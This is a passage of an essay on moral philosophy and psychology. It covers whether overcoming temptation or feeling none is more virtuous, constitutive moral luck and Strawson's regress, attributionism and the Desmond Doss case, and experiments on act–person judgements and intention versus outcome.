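Stohr (2003), in *Moral Cacophony*, questions the ranking itself. She uses "harmony thesis" for the view that a virtuous person's feelings agree with her judgement about what to do, so that she finds acting well easy and pleasant. Schroeder (2016), in *The Harmony Thesis and the Problem of Continence in Contemporary Virtue Ethics*, says that most contemporary virtue ethicists follow Aristotle in accepting it. Stohr argues that a virtuous person will sometimes find the right act painful and difficult.

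Suppose the owner of a small firm has to dismiss ten loyal employees to save the jobs of the other forty. If she does it easily and goes cheerfully to lunch, something is wrong with her. A better person would dread the conversations and might lie awake the night before.

A defender of the harmony thesis could reply that the owner feels sorrow but no temptation. She does not want to let the firm collapse, so she is not in Gabriella's position. This reply works for many cases, but not all. A mother who has to report her violent son to the police may long to hide him. She is tempted to do wrong out of love, which is hardly a fault. Schuster explains that critics of the traditional view think even the best person may feel conflicted when acting well means sacrificing something of real value.

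Stohr therefore bases the distinction between virtue and self-control on Aristotle's division of goods into noble and base instead. A person shows virtue when her feelings match her correct judgements about what is valuable, and mere self-control when they don't. The owner's pain matches the value of ten people's jobs, and the mother's longing matches the value of her son's freedom and her bond with him. Gabriella knows that stolen money is not worth having, but she wants it anyway. Aristotle says that the more virtuous a brave man is, the more the prospect of death pains him, because his life is more worth living.

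This is a better test than ease, and we can use it without settling whether acts or traits come first. Hurka's standard of proportionate concern is much the same, and he can apply it to the feelings someone has on a single occasion. On his view, Gabriella's wish to steal makes her response to the wallet worse than Katy's, even if she has never had such a wish before. Aristotle would add that the wish reveals a defect in her character, though one wish is weak evidence for that.

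In *The continence of virtue*, Scarre (2013) goes further and denies that there is a sharp line between virtue and self-control. He regards virtue as self-control that practice has made more stable, effective and self-aware. This account fits the frightened recruit who gradually learns to stand his ground better than it fits Victor, who has become reliable through years of practice but still enjoys other people's fear as much as ever.

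### Effort as a sign of commitment

Many people will still feel that Gabriella achieved something and Katy did not. *Temptation and Easy Virtue* contrasts an "Overcoming" conception of virtue, which favours Gabriella, with a "Unity" conception, which favours Katy, and argues that each is partly right. The Overcoming conception appeals to us because someone who does good too easily seems to deserve little credit for choosing it.

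One way to accept both is to say that Katy is the better person and Gabriella deserves more credit. In *But Does It Hurt?*, Murphy makes a similar distinction about charity. A rich woman may do enormous good by giving money she will never miss. Murphy thinks her gift can be among the morally best acts even if she sacrifices nothing, but that sacrifice matters to what she deserves for it.

*Praiseworthiness and Motivational Enhancement*, which discusses drugs that would make people more motivated, offers one explanation of why effort should earn credit. It holds that people deserve praise mainly for choosing something valuable and committing themselves to it despite the burdens involved. The unpleasantness of struggling is one such burden, and it is often a good sign of how strong the commitment is.

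Suppose we could measure the strength of motives, and Gabriella's desire for the cash had a strength of 40. Because she returned the wallet, we know that her concern to do right was stronger than that. Katy had nothing to overcome, so her concern might be 90 or only 5. If it is 90, she has the stronger concern and no bad desire, and it is hard to see why Gabriella should get more credit. If it is 5, Katy may have returned the wallet only because she is too rich to care about the cash. Gabriella's struggle is therefore evidence of how strong her concern is, and we have no such evidence about Katy, but this doesn't mean that Gabriella's act was better.

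### Quick and slow decisions

Psychologists have tested whether people admire effortless goodness more than temptation overcome. In the first experiment of *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012), 119 students and local residents in Berkeley read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided only after "long and careful deliberation". Participants thought Justin had the better character when both men handed the wallet in, and the worse character when both kept the money. They also thought Justin was more certain of his decision, which accounted for the difference in their ratings.

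In the second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose wealthy employer offers to adopt her son and triple her salary. She suspects he may have bad intentions towards the boy. Each student read one version, in which she accepts or refuses after either three seconds or three days. Students judged her more harshly for accepting at once than after three days. When she refused, they judged her only slightly better for doing so at once, and that difference could have been due to chance.

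A slow decision is an uncertain sign of temptation. People seem to treat slowness as a sign of closely matched motives, so if Pamela took three days to refuse the money, they would likely conclude that it attracted her. But people also take time when they want to get a decision right.

### What children and adults reward

In *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom described the temptation directly to participants. In their first experiment, detailed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults heard about two children who had promised to do a chore, such as tidying up toys. Both kept the promise, but one felt torn and found it hard. Asked who should get a prize for doing something good, 78 percent of the children chose the one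 who felt no conflict, while 69 percent of the adults chose the one who felt torn. In later experiments, with children up to eight and stories about helping a sibling or lying to a parent, children and adults disagreed in the same way about who was "more good".

Starmans suggests that young children rarely want to be good and bad at the same time, and come to value willpower as they experience such conflicts themselves. Zhao and Kushnir (2022), in *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, suspected that the children had trouble with the idea of inner conflict. They kept the general form of the stories but no longer said that the tempted child also wanted to do the right thing. In one story, Mary really wants to play outside but helps her brother look for his ball, while another girl helps when there is nothing else she wants to do. The first study had 112 children and 92 adults. The second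 had 72 younger children and 101 adults, and in some of its stories helping took physical effort rather than giving up something fun, such as climbing the stairs to fetch the ball instead of reaching behind the sofa.

| Age | Favoured the child who gave up a pleasure (first study) | Gave up a pleasure (second study) | Made a physical effort (second study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 27% | 25% | 36% |
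| 6–7 | 45% | 53% | 70% |
| 8–9 | 71% | not tested | not tested |
| Adults | 75% | 80% | 87% |

So children come to value difficult good deeds earlier than Starmans and Bloom's results suggested, and they value physical effort before they value giving up a pleasure. Only the youngest consistently preferred the child who found it easy to do good.

Zhao and Kushnir also asked how much each child in the story wanted to do the right thing. On a scale from 0 to 2, adults in the first study gave 1.42 to the child with nothing to give up and 0.74 to the child who made a sacrifice. Yet they usually awarded the prize to the child who made the sacrifice, apparently for what she gave up rather than for a stronger wish to do right. This counts against the view that ordinary people value effort only as a sign of a good motive.

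### Diets and marriages

Berman and Small (2018), in *Discipline and desire*, proposed that people value willpower when a temptation is merely unwise, but value the absence of temptation, which they call purity, when the temptation is immoral. They first asked 151 people to recall doing something good, either by using willpower or without feeling tempted. The memories of willpower were mostly about benefiting oneself, while the memories of acting without temptation were more often about helping someone else.

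In their second study, 154 people compared pairs of characters who both made the good choice, though one had felt tempted and the other had not. On a scale from −4 to +4, with positive numbers favouring the tempted person, the average was +0.38 for non-moral temptations, such as skipping the gym to eat pizza with friends, and −0.86 for immoral ones, such as stealing scissors from the office. The seriousness of the consequences did not explain the difference. In one of the non-moral stories, a diabetic was tempted by chocolate cake, and participants thought eating it would do more damage than stealing the scissors.

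Another of the immoral temptations was to refuse a kidney to a sibling who needed one. Participants thought less of the brother who felt torn, although giving up a kidney is a real sacrifice, which Stohr would expect a good person to find hard. Perhaps they took his hesitation to mean he didn't love his sibling enough.

In a third study, with 227 people, Michael always leaves the last slice of pizza for George, who has been ill. Participants thought better of Michael if he had badly wanted the pizza (6.64 out of 9) than if he hadn't (5.46). If he had instead been tempted to take the slice to stop George from having it, they did not think better of him for overcoming the temptation (6.03, against 6.38 without it).

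In the fourth study, 217 students read about Kevin, who either refuses dessert while on a diet or turns down an advance from his wife's sister. They rated how virtuous he was on a scale from 1 to 9:

| | Still tempted | Formerly tempted | Never tempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to his diet | 6.61 | 6.21 | 5.11 |
| Stays faithful to his wife | 5.62 | 5.76 | 6.68 |

The reformed husband has rid himself of the bad desire, so by Aristotle's standard he could now be fully virtuous, but the students rated him about as low as the husband who still felt it. In a follow-up where a prostitute, rather than his sister-in-law, propositioned Kevin, the reformed husband's rating fell between those of the other two.

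### Why the results conflict

Starmans and Bloom had found that adults prefer the person who overcomes temptation, and Berman and Small had found the opposite for immoral temptations. To explain the discrepancy, McManus and colleagues asked members of the public to write stories in which overcoming an immoral temptation would be more virtuous than never feeling it, and based their own stories on these. Of 350 other people who judged the resulting stories, between 72 and 75 percent still favoured the person who felt no temptation, whether they were asked Starmans and Bloom's question or Berman and Small's. In a second study, with 225 people, the figure was 78 percent when giving in would have harmed a stranger and 81 percent when it would have harmed a friend or sibling. The tempted person was not the majority's choice in any of the stories.

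These percentages make the preference look stronger than it was, because they count everyone whose average answer leaned towards the untempted person, however slightly. On a scale where 0 meant "equally virtuous" and 4 was the strongest preference, the average was about 1.

The preference may also matter little compared with what the person does. In the working paper *Temptation and Virtue*, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2025) asked 141 people to judge characters who did either the right or the wrong thing, with or without inner conflict. One character, Mary, is deciding whether to smoke at an asthmatic boy's birthday party. On a seven-point scale, doing the wrong thing lowered a character's rating by nearly three points. Among characters who did right, feeling conflicted lowered it by only 0.13, which could have been due to chance. About 94 percent of participants rated conflicted people who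 did right above conflicted people who did wrong, while only 49 percent rated unconflicted people who did right above conflicted people who did right.

Furr, Prentice and colleagues (2024) compared more influences in *Is Doing Good Good Enough?*, using 150 stories and over 1,200 participants. Participants' judgments of how moral a person was depended on what the person did, why they did it, whether they sacrificed anything and whether they felt tempted not to do it. The purity of the motive had the strongest effect. Participants generally preferred people who did good automatically to those who had to deliberate and make an effort. So sacrifice and temptation are separate influences, although stories like the one about Mary and her brother's ball combine them.

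Mazzuchi and colleagues then tested possible reasons for the conflicting results. One was that Starmans and Bloom's characters were children, and adults might be more forgiving of a tempted child. In the test, 93 people read about children and adults with innocent temptations, such as watching football instead of working. They praised the tempted characters more, and the difference was about the same for children and adults.

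The stories also described the untempted person differently. Starmans and Bloom's untempted child "doesn't like playing outside", so she gave up nothing by staying in to tidy up and hardly had a choice to make. McManus and colleagues said only that Katy did not want to steal. In a study of 328 people, 63 percent gave more praise to the tempted person when the story said the other person disliked the tempting activity, and 53 percent did when it left this out. The wording therefore explains part of the discrepancy, but changing it did not reverse the preference.

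The kind of temptation seems to matter more. Wanting to steal is bad in itself, but wanting to play outside is not, even if it is wrong to break a promise to do it. In a fourth study, 310 people read both kinds of story. For immoral temptations, they gave more praise to the untempted person, as Berman and Small would predict. For innocent ones, the result depended on the order of the stories: 56 percent gave more praise to the tempted person when the innocent temptations came first, compared with 33 percent when the immoral ones came first or the two were mixed.

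Mazzuchi and colleagues suggest that skipping television to clean your flat looks unimpressive after you have read about people resisting theft. This could explain why people who read the immoral stories first gave less praise to everyone in the innocent ones, but not why the tempted person lost his advantage over the untempted one. Participants also judged which of the two had acted more morally, and on average they favoured the untempted person even for innocent temptations. In the previous study, participants had favoured the tempted person when asked the same question about similar stories. Mixing innocent and immoral stories may explain the difference, but the team had also replaced some of the stories.

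The difference between innocent and immoral temptations also doesn't explain everything in the earlier studies. Zhao and Kushnir's participants were slightly more likely to favour the child who gave something up when the story was about telling her mother the truth than when it was about washing dishes. Adults may admire someone who gives something up to be honest and still think less of someone who longs to deceive.

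### From ratings to merit

These experiments suggest that people sometimes, but not always, admire a struggle. Like Hurka's examples of ordinary speech, they are weaker evidence about who is actually better, especially when the order of the stories changes people's answers.

The questions differed too. Someone can consistently award Gabriella a prize for what she did, say that Katy is more virtuous, and think that both deserve the same praise. The adults in Starmans and Bloom's study favoured the tempted person both when awarding a prize and when judging who was "more good", so the choice of words can't explain all the disagreement. But a philosopher who wants to know about credit should not rely on a question about character.

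People may also be predicting behaviour rather than assessing what someone has done. Berman and Small asked students how likely Kevin was to cheat on his wife in the future. On a nine-point scale, they gave 3.20 if he had never felt tempted, 4.73 if he had reformed and 5.46 if he still felt tempted. It is reasonable to trust the never-tempted Kevin most, but that does not mean he acted better on the night in question. An experimenter could try to separate the two judgements by telling people that Kevin stayed faithful until he died.

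Finally, people's answers may depend on where they assume a temptation comes from. McManus and colleagues told their readers that Gabriella wanted to steal the cash, but not whether she was behind with her rent. If Foot is right, readers needed to know that to judge how much virtue she showed by giving it back.

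## Whether people deserve credit for a character they did not choose

Katy didn't want the cash in the wallet she found, and Gabriella did. Neither of them chose to be that way, at least at first. If Katy owes her honesty to a placid temperament and sensible parents, it is not obvious why anyone should give her credit for it, or think less of Gabriella for lacking it.

### What people start with

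In book six of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle accepts that people are in some sense just, brave or fitted for self-control from birth. But children and animals have such tendencies too, and these can do harm when reason doesn't guide them. He compares natural virtue to a strong body without sight, which may stumble badly. Ruth, who is warm by nature, might have bundled her neighbour into the car just as readily if the woman had injured her spine and needed to lie still. A person can also have one natural virtue without another, such as bravery without fairness, whereas Aristotle thinks that virtues in the strict sense come together because they all depend on practical wisdom.

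Aristotle faults natural virtue for lacking practical wisdom, not for being unearned. He would not think less of a man who owed his practical wisdom to excellent teachers.

Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, taught that human nature is good. Ramsey (2018), in *Mengzi’s Moral Psychology, Part 1*, explains that Mencius thought everyone has four moral "sprouts": compassion, shame, respect, and a sense of what to approve and disapprove. With cultivation, these grow into benevolence, righteousness, propriety and wisdom. As evidence, Mencius said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity, and not in the hope of pleasing the child's parents. Hurka could call that pity virtuous in itself, but Mencius saw it as only a beginning. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, he warned that people who fail to develop their sprouts cannot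 even serve their own parents.

Xunzi, a Confucian of the following century, replied that human nature is bad and that Mencius had confused it with the results of deliberate effort. He wrote that people need teachers and rules just as crooked wood needs steaming and pressing to become straight. The two men may have disagreed less about human nature than this suggests. Schwitzgebel (2005), in *Human Nature and Moral Development*, interprets their claims largely as views about moral education. Wong (2015), in *Early Confucian Philosophy and the Development of Compassion*, thinks the images of growing and crafting each capture part of the truth.

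Xunzi's view seems to give good people a stronger claim to credit, because they have worked for their goodness. He also thought that anyone could become a sage, although, as *Xunzi and Mencius Meld* points out, not everyone puts in the effort. But then we need to explain why some people do. If they were more diligent by nature or had better teachers, they were still lucky.

Studies of twins suggest that children don't all start with the same disposition to kindness. Researchers compare identical twins, who share virtually all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. If ratings of kindness correlated at 0.60 for identical pairs and 0.35 for fraternal pairs, the simplest method would double the difference to estimate a heritability of 0.50. In a 2006 study of more than 9,000 pairs of twins, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin used parents'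 ratings of how helpful and considerate the children were. They estimated heritability at about 0.32 at age two and 0.61 at age seven. Parents may exaggerate how alike identical twins are, but teachers' ratings at age seven gave a broadly similar result.

A heritability of 0.61 describes the differences between children in one population, not how much of a particular girl's kindness comes from her genes. If every child in a town received equally loving care, the heritability of kindness there would probably rise, because care could no longer explain why some children were kinder than others, even though it would matter as much as before. Highly heritable traits can also change, as height did when better food made whole generations taller. How much of a child's kindness comes from genes and how much from family life hardly matters to the question of credit, since a child chooses neither.

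### Luck in being who one is

Nagel argues in *Moral Luck* (1979) that constitutive luck, or luck in what a person is like, creates a conflict in our moral judgments. We think it unfair to judge people morally for what they cannot control, yet we constantly do so. Nagel's example is a man who envies other people's success but congratulates them cordially and does nothing to spoil it. We still think badly of him for his envy, although he cannot help feeling it.

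Kant would say that it makes no sense to condemn a man for being envious, because that means saying he ought not to be envious, not just that it is a pity he is, and nobody can be obliged to have feelings at will. Nagel finds this reasoning persuasive but cannot accept its conclusion. He observes that we go back to judging people for envy as soon as the argument is over, and he leaves the conflict unresolved.

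Bernard Williams, whose essay "Moral Luck" prompted Nagel's essay of the same name, thought that Kant's view attracts people because it seems just. On that view, anyone can live a good moral life, whatever their birth or upbringing, which Williams says offers "solace to a sense of the world's unfairness". Some ancient philosophers believed that a sage was safe from misfortune, but on their view a person needed luck to be capable of becoming one. In the text that Information Philosopher reproduces, Williams calls it a "bitter truth" that morality is subject to constitutive luck.

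The view that luck can never affect what people deserve also has a consequence that few people could believe. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, describes two citizens who come across a beggar. One had a good upbringing and stops to help. The other had a bad upbringing and walks on, but would have helped if he had been raised well. On this view, the man who walked on deserves as much praise as the man who stopped.

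### Strawson's regress

One might try to avoid the problem by giving people credit for their choices and not for their characters. Victor would then get credit for resisting his cruel impulses, however he came by them. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that choices are no better off:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally, including what she values and wants.
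2. To be truly responsible for what she does, she must therefore be truly responsible for being like that, at least in the respects that matter.
3. For this, she must have consciously chosen to be like that, and succeeded.
4. But she could make such a choice only in the light of values she already had.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those values too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.
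6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Suppose Owen decided at twenty to become more patient. He did so because he already cared about the people his temper upset, and he kept it up because he was already persistent. Perhaps he owed his persistence to a resolution he made at fifteen. But if we keep tracing his character back, we eventually reach traits he did not choose, which came from early influences such as his mother telling him to share his cake.

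Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he says that both the wish to change and the success of the attempt depend on what they are already like. If some of our decisions have no determining cause, that does not earn us credit for our character either, because a person who became generous through a random event in her brain would merely be lucky.

Strawson uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that eternal reward in heaven or torment in hell could be just. He thinks that without it, punishing people for their actions is no more just than punishing them for their natural hair colour. He doesn't expect anyone to feel this in daily life. Someone outside a shop, choosing between spending her last ten-pound note on a cake and giving it to Oxfam, will feel entirely free even if she accepts every step of the argument. The Stanford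 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* counts Spinoza and Nietzsche among earlier philosophers who denied that anyone deserves praise or blame in this basic way. Philosophers who hold this view could still praise Ruth to encourage her.

Strawson's argument does not support the view that people deserve credit for their choices but not for their character. Victor's willpower is as much a part of his character as Ruth's warmth is of hers. Anyone who denies Ruth credit because her temperament was a matter of luck must explain why Victor's willpower was not.

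### Making one's own character

Aristotle thought that people help make their own characters. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that a man becomes unjust by cheating, and that only a senseless person could fail to know that such acts form character. Once unjust, the man can't become just merely by wishing. Aristotle compares him to someone who has dropped a stone down a hole and can't get it back, although it was up to him whether to drop it.

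Aristotle also considers an objection close to Strawson's second step, that everyone pursues what seems good to him and his character determines what seems good. He replies that a man who is somehow responsible for his character is also somehow responsible for what seems good to him. He adds that if vice is involuntary, virtue must be too, so we can't excuse bad people on this ground and still praise good ones.

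In Ross's translation, Aristotle says that we are "somehow partly responsible" for our states of character, and Grgić takes "somehow" as a real qualification. Ott, in *Aristotle and Plato on Character*, reports that several scholars deny that Aristotle held us fully responsible. Ott himself thinks Aristotle's chapter is directed mainly against Plato, who claimed that vice is involuntary.

Aristotle also says that we control our actions from beginning to end but control only the beginning of our dispositions, which then develop as imperceptibly as an illness. This fits a man who starts drinking heavily at thirty better than it fits a child. Owen had least control at the beginning, when his mother was deciding for him. If early training matters as much as he says, Aristotle can claim that we are partly responsible for our characters, but our share of the responsibility is not very large.

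In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), Kant wrote that a person must have made himself good or evil by free choice, since otherwise he would be neither. He applied this even to the basic disposition behind all of a person's particular choices. No choice at a particular time could have produced that disposition, so Kant held that each person adopts it freely, but not at any point in time. On this view, character is itself chosen, so the contrast between character and chosen action largely disappears.

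Kant saw that if someone adopted a basic principle because of another principle, we could ask why they adopted that one, and so on without end. He answered that the first ground of the choice is beyond our understanding, but this does not explain how such a choice could earn anyone credit. Strawson objects to all theories of a self that stands apart from its character and decides what to do. He argues that whatever this self decides, it does so either because of what it is like or by chance.

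Jean-Paul Sartre tried to explain how people are responsible for their characters without appealing to a choice outside time. In a 1945 lecture, he said that a coward makes himself a coward by what he does. He argued that a nervous temperament is not an act, so a man who has one becomes a coward only by giving way, and he can stop. Sartre concluded, in words Strawson quotes, that "man is responsible for what he is". He was right that two nervous men can turn out very differently. But if we try to explain why one gave way and the other didn't, we soon have to refer to what each was like. Sartre later called some of his claims about freedom incautious, though he never gave up the idea that people are responsible in the end for what becomes of them.

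Hartman replies more modestly that true responsibility never required anyone to create herself. Self-creation is impossible even in principle, because a person would have to be responsible for herself before the act that first made her responsible. Hartman doubts that ordinary people ever believed they had done this. He suggests that responsibility starts small, when a child can first understand moral reasons and act on them, and grows as she makes choices and those choices shape her. The first responsible act does not need an earlier one, just as Owen did not need to know any grammar before he started learning it.

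On this account, some constitutive luck damages a person's ability to respond to moral reasons. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up admiring his father and later has people tortured on a whim. We hesitate to hold him fully responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see what was wrong with torturing people. Other luck gives people that ability, without which nobody could be responsible for anything. Most constitutive luck, such as a fondness for green curry, does neither. Hartman thinks people find Strawson's argument attractive because they start from cases like JoJo's and generalise to every unchosen trait.

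Hartman admits that explaining why a claim is attractive doesn't show it to be false. Strawson can also point out that his argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with, and that only two had rejected it in fifteen years. But the students may have been thinking of hell. Strawson seems right about that case, since it is hard to see how anyone could deserve eternal torment for acts that came from a nature he did not give himself, but thanking Ruth requires much less justification.

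### Judging traits nobody chose

Another answer is that we can judge people's character without asking whether they chose it. Hume pointed out in the *Treatise* that courage and constancy are no more voluntary than good judgement, and that hardly anyone can cure a naturally bad temper. He thought moralists emphasised what is voluntary because praise and punishment can change how people act but not how clever they are.

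The American philosopher Robert Adams defended a similar view in "Involuntary Sins" (1985). A man who realises that he has been ungrateful reproaches himself for his ingratitude, not only for having failed earlier to work on becoming more grateful. Adams also considers someone who learned vile beliefs in the Hitler Youth and sincerely holds them. Adams thinks these beliefs are now part of what he is morally, however he came by them, and that we may reproach him for them.

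This helps to answer Strawson's comparison with hair. Envy, unlike red hair, is an attitude toward another person's success, so we can ask the envious man what he has against that success. His envy is a mistake about what matters, and it is his mistake even if he learned it from his father. But this shows only that we may think badly of him, not that we may demand an apology or punish him.

Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of judgement. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses what she is like and what she values. Holding her *accountable* means demanding that she meet a standard and blaming or penalising her if she doesn't, which is fair only if she had a reasonable opportunity to meet it. Watson discussed Robert Harris, who murdered two boys in California and whose parents had abused him throughout his childhood. The murders expressed Harris's own callousness, so they were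 attributable to him, but his childhood makes it doubtful how far he was accountable for them.

Praise is less demanding than blame in one respect, because calling Ruth kind doesn't impose a burden she should have had a chance to avoid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers question whether deserving praise requires the same capacities as deserving blame. We can therefore admire Ruth's kindness without deciding whether she earned it. But people seem to earn credit, in the narrower sense, by doing something.

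### The same attitudes, but only one person acts

Some philosophers, known as attributionists, hold that people are fundamentally responsible only for their attitudes, including their judgements about what matters. They think we are responsible for our acts because the acts reflect these attitudes. It seems to follow that two people with exactly the same attitudes always deserve the same praise or blame. Matthew Talbert, who holds this view, imagines a British pilot who fully shared the intentions of those who bombed Dresden in 1945 but was too ill to fly. Talbert thinks that if the pilots who flew are to blame for their attitude to killing civilians, the ill pilot is equally to blame.

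Daniel Miller, in *Attributionism and Degrees of Praiseworthiness*, tests this with a case of heroism. Desmond Doss was an American army medic who refused to carry a gun. At Okinawa in 1945, after the other able-bodied soldiers had retreated down a 400-foot cliff, he stayed at the top and dragged wounded men to the edge one at a time. He is credited with saving 75 of them in twelve hours. Miller compares him with three imaginary counterparts:

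- The first has an accident at the shipyard where he works and never joins the army. If he had joined, he would have done what Doss did.
- The second goes to Okinawa with the same attitudes as Doss but breaks his leg while climbing the cliff, and spends the battle in his tent.
- The third does everything Doss did, but a sniper kills each man he lowers.

Attributionists can easily give Doss more praise than the man at the shipyard, who never came to care about those particular soldiers. They have more trouble with the man in the tent, because he is what Miller calls an "attitude duplicate" of Doss. Miller finds it very implausible that this man deserves as much praise as Doss while he sits eating his lunch.

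An attributionist might answer that Doss showed his good attitudes 75 times. Miller replies that if attitudes are what earn praise, showing the same attitude again does not add a new one. The attributionist also cannot easily say that Doss formed a new attitude towards each wounded man. Attributionists allow that people have attitudes they have never consciously noticed, so the man in the tent could have had those attitudes too.

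Miller thinks the difference is effort, sacrifice, or both, since each requires a person to act. Doss did exhausting work for hours, and wounds he received some days later left him unable to return to full-time work. Results can't be the whole explanation, because the counterpart whose men all died also seems to deserve more praise than the man in the tent. Miller tentatively suggests that we praise heroes partly to compensate them for what they lost. But he sees a difficulty with this, because a hero who had received enough praise would no longer deserve any.

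Much depends on what "praise" includes. Miller counts both gratitude and esteem. In his example, two friends promise to help him move house, but one falls ill on the day. He owes special thanks to the friend who helped, but has no reason to think less of the one who fell ill. Perhaps Doss and his duplicate likewise deserve equal esteem but unequal gratitude.

This reply is more convincing in the furniture case than in the Okinawa case. After each rescue, Doss prayed for help to get one more. The man in the tent, however willing, never had to stay willing through a fortieth trip under fire. Even if we know that he would have, only Doss did. So the credit a person has earned seems to depend on more than his attitudes, even if they determine how good he is.

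Miller's argument also supports giving Victor more credit. If a man grew up in a racist family and now struggles against the reactions it left him with, Miller thinks he deserves extra praise for the effort, because he is not responsible for having those reactions. If the same is true of Victor's cruelty, he may deserve more praise than Ruth for driving to the hospital and still be a worse person than she is.

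### The kind person who never gets the chance

Owen, at his weather station, is in one way like the counterpart at the shipyard. He had never heard of the woman on the night she fell ill, so although he was disposed to care about people like her, he felt no concern for her in particular. Even an attributionist can therefore give Ruth credit for that concern, which Owen lacked.

Suppose instead that Owen heard the woman's call on his radio and longed to help, but snow had closed the only road. His attitudes might have matched Ruth's exactly, and Hume would have thought as well of him as of her. If Miller is right, Ruth still earned credit that Owen did not, because she got up and drove. If Owen had set out on foot and walked for hours before the storm forced him back, he might have earned more credit than Ruth did, even though he helped no one.

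If a man learned kindness as a boy, his parents deserve much of the credit for it, and he deserves some for whatever he has done since to keep it. Hume and Adams would count his kindness in his favour wherever it came from. Sartre would not, because he thought there was no love apart from loving acts, and presumably no kindness apart from kind acts. That seems too strict, unless we also accept that a man full of envy he never expresses is not envious.

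Nagel describes the opposite case, a German who moves to Argentina on business in 1930 and leads a quiet, harmless life there. If he had stayed in Germany, he might have become an officer in a concentration camp. Nagel says we judge people for what they do, and nobody would punish this man for crimes he never had the chance to commit. For the same reason, we can't give Owen credit for rescues he would have carried out. But if the emigrant already despised the people he would have guarded, his neighbours in Argentina had good reason to think badly of him.

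## How people judge acts and persons in experiments

Nagel's emigrant had done nothing wrong, so his neighbours in Argentina could judge only his character. More often, people see someone do something and judge both the act and the person. Hurka believes that people using common sense judge the act by its motive, whatever the person is usually like. Psychologists have tested how far people separate the two judgements.

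### The worse act and the worse person

Many psychologists have studied moral judgement by asking people whether acts such as lying or killing are wrong. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015), in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*, argue that people are often more interested in whether the person who acted is good or bad. On their account, people treat acts largely as signs of lasting traits such as integrity and empathy, because they need to know whom they can trust. This draws on Hume's argument that actions matter as signs of character.

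People don't always think the worse act was done by the worse person. Psychologists call this an act–person dissociation. In one experiment, participants read about a man who attacked either his girlfriend or her cat. They thought attacking the girlfriend was more immoral, but that the man who attacked the cat was more cold-hearted and sadistic. In another, participants thought assaulting a colleague was more immoral than muttering a racial slur about him that nobody heard. Yet they took the slur as a stronger sign of bad character, and were less willing to be friends with the man who muttered it.

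People can also approve of an act but think less of the person for doing it. Participants thought a hospital administrator made a praiseworthy decision when he bought equipment that would save many future patients instead of paying for one little boy's operation. But they thought his character was deficient, apparently because he seemed to lack empathy. They still rated him a better leader than an administrator who saved the boy.

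In *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013) asked participants to judge people who had done something harmful or disgusting. Participants judged the act more harshly than the person's character when he did it to someone else, but judged his character more harshly when he did it to himself.

Replications have supported some of this research. In *The pipeline project* (Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues, 2016), 25 research groups repeated ten unpublished experiments by Uhlmann and his collaborators, six of which tested the person-centred account. In one of those six, participants thought that a medical researcher who experiments on animals does more praiseworthy work than a pet groomer but is a worse person. Six of the ten findings held up by every criterion, though not necessarily the six that tested the account. Two were not supported, and the other two were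 weaker or narrower than the originals. In *Morality is Personal*, Landy and Uhlmann (2018) call the evidence for the account "highly replicable", a stronger claim than these figures alone justify.

Both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept these results, because the experiments mostly compare how wrong an act was with how bad the person is, and nobody denies that these can differ. Aristotle and Hurka disagree about other questions, such as whether a man's attack on a cat is cruel if he has never done anything like it before.

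In an unpublished study that Uhlmann and colleagues describe, participants who learned that a killer had enjoyed the killing thought worse of him but did not think the killing more wrong. People would probably respond similarly to Victor's pleasure in his neighbour's fear.

### Intention and outcome

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, begins with two friends who each drive home drunk and lose control on an icy road. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine. If the girl died, Peter would face two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Most people feel the two men behaved equally wrongly but would hesitate to punish them equally.

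To find out what lies behind such judgements, Cushman wrote stories that independently varied what a person wanted, what they believed and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she either believes that the heat will reach it or doesn't. Then the partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. Different groups of 160 people answered different questions about the stories. The table gives the share of the variation in their answers that each factor explained.

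| Question | What Jenny believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was her behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected judgements of wrongness but substantially affected blame and punishment. What Jenny wanted did affect how wrong people thought her act was, but this need not conflict with the idea that an act can be right whatever its motive. Her beliefs and desires together largely determine what she is trying to do, which Mill called her intention, and he thought that intention affects whether an act is right.

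Belief mattered more than desire, which Cushman finds intuitive. Someone who serves a guest a cake she believes is poisoned does wrong, even if she wishes the guest no harm. If she merely hopes the cake is poisoned but doesn't believe it is, she does nothing wrong by serving it. Hurka could agree and add that her hope is still malicious.

In a further experiment, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal but then gets burned by picking up another hot piece. People blamed Jenny less in this version than when nobody got hurt, even if she had been trying to burn her partner. Cushman explains this by proposing that people judge through two processes at once. They start from the harm and work out who caused it, and they also start from the act and consider the person's state of mind. When the partner gets burned by other means, the first process leads people to partly clear Jenny because she didn't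 cause the burn. When nobody gets burned, there is no harm to explain, so people judge only her state of mind.

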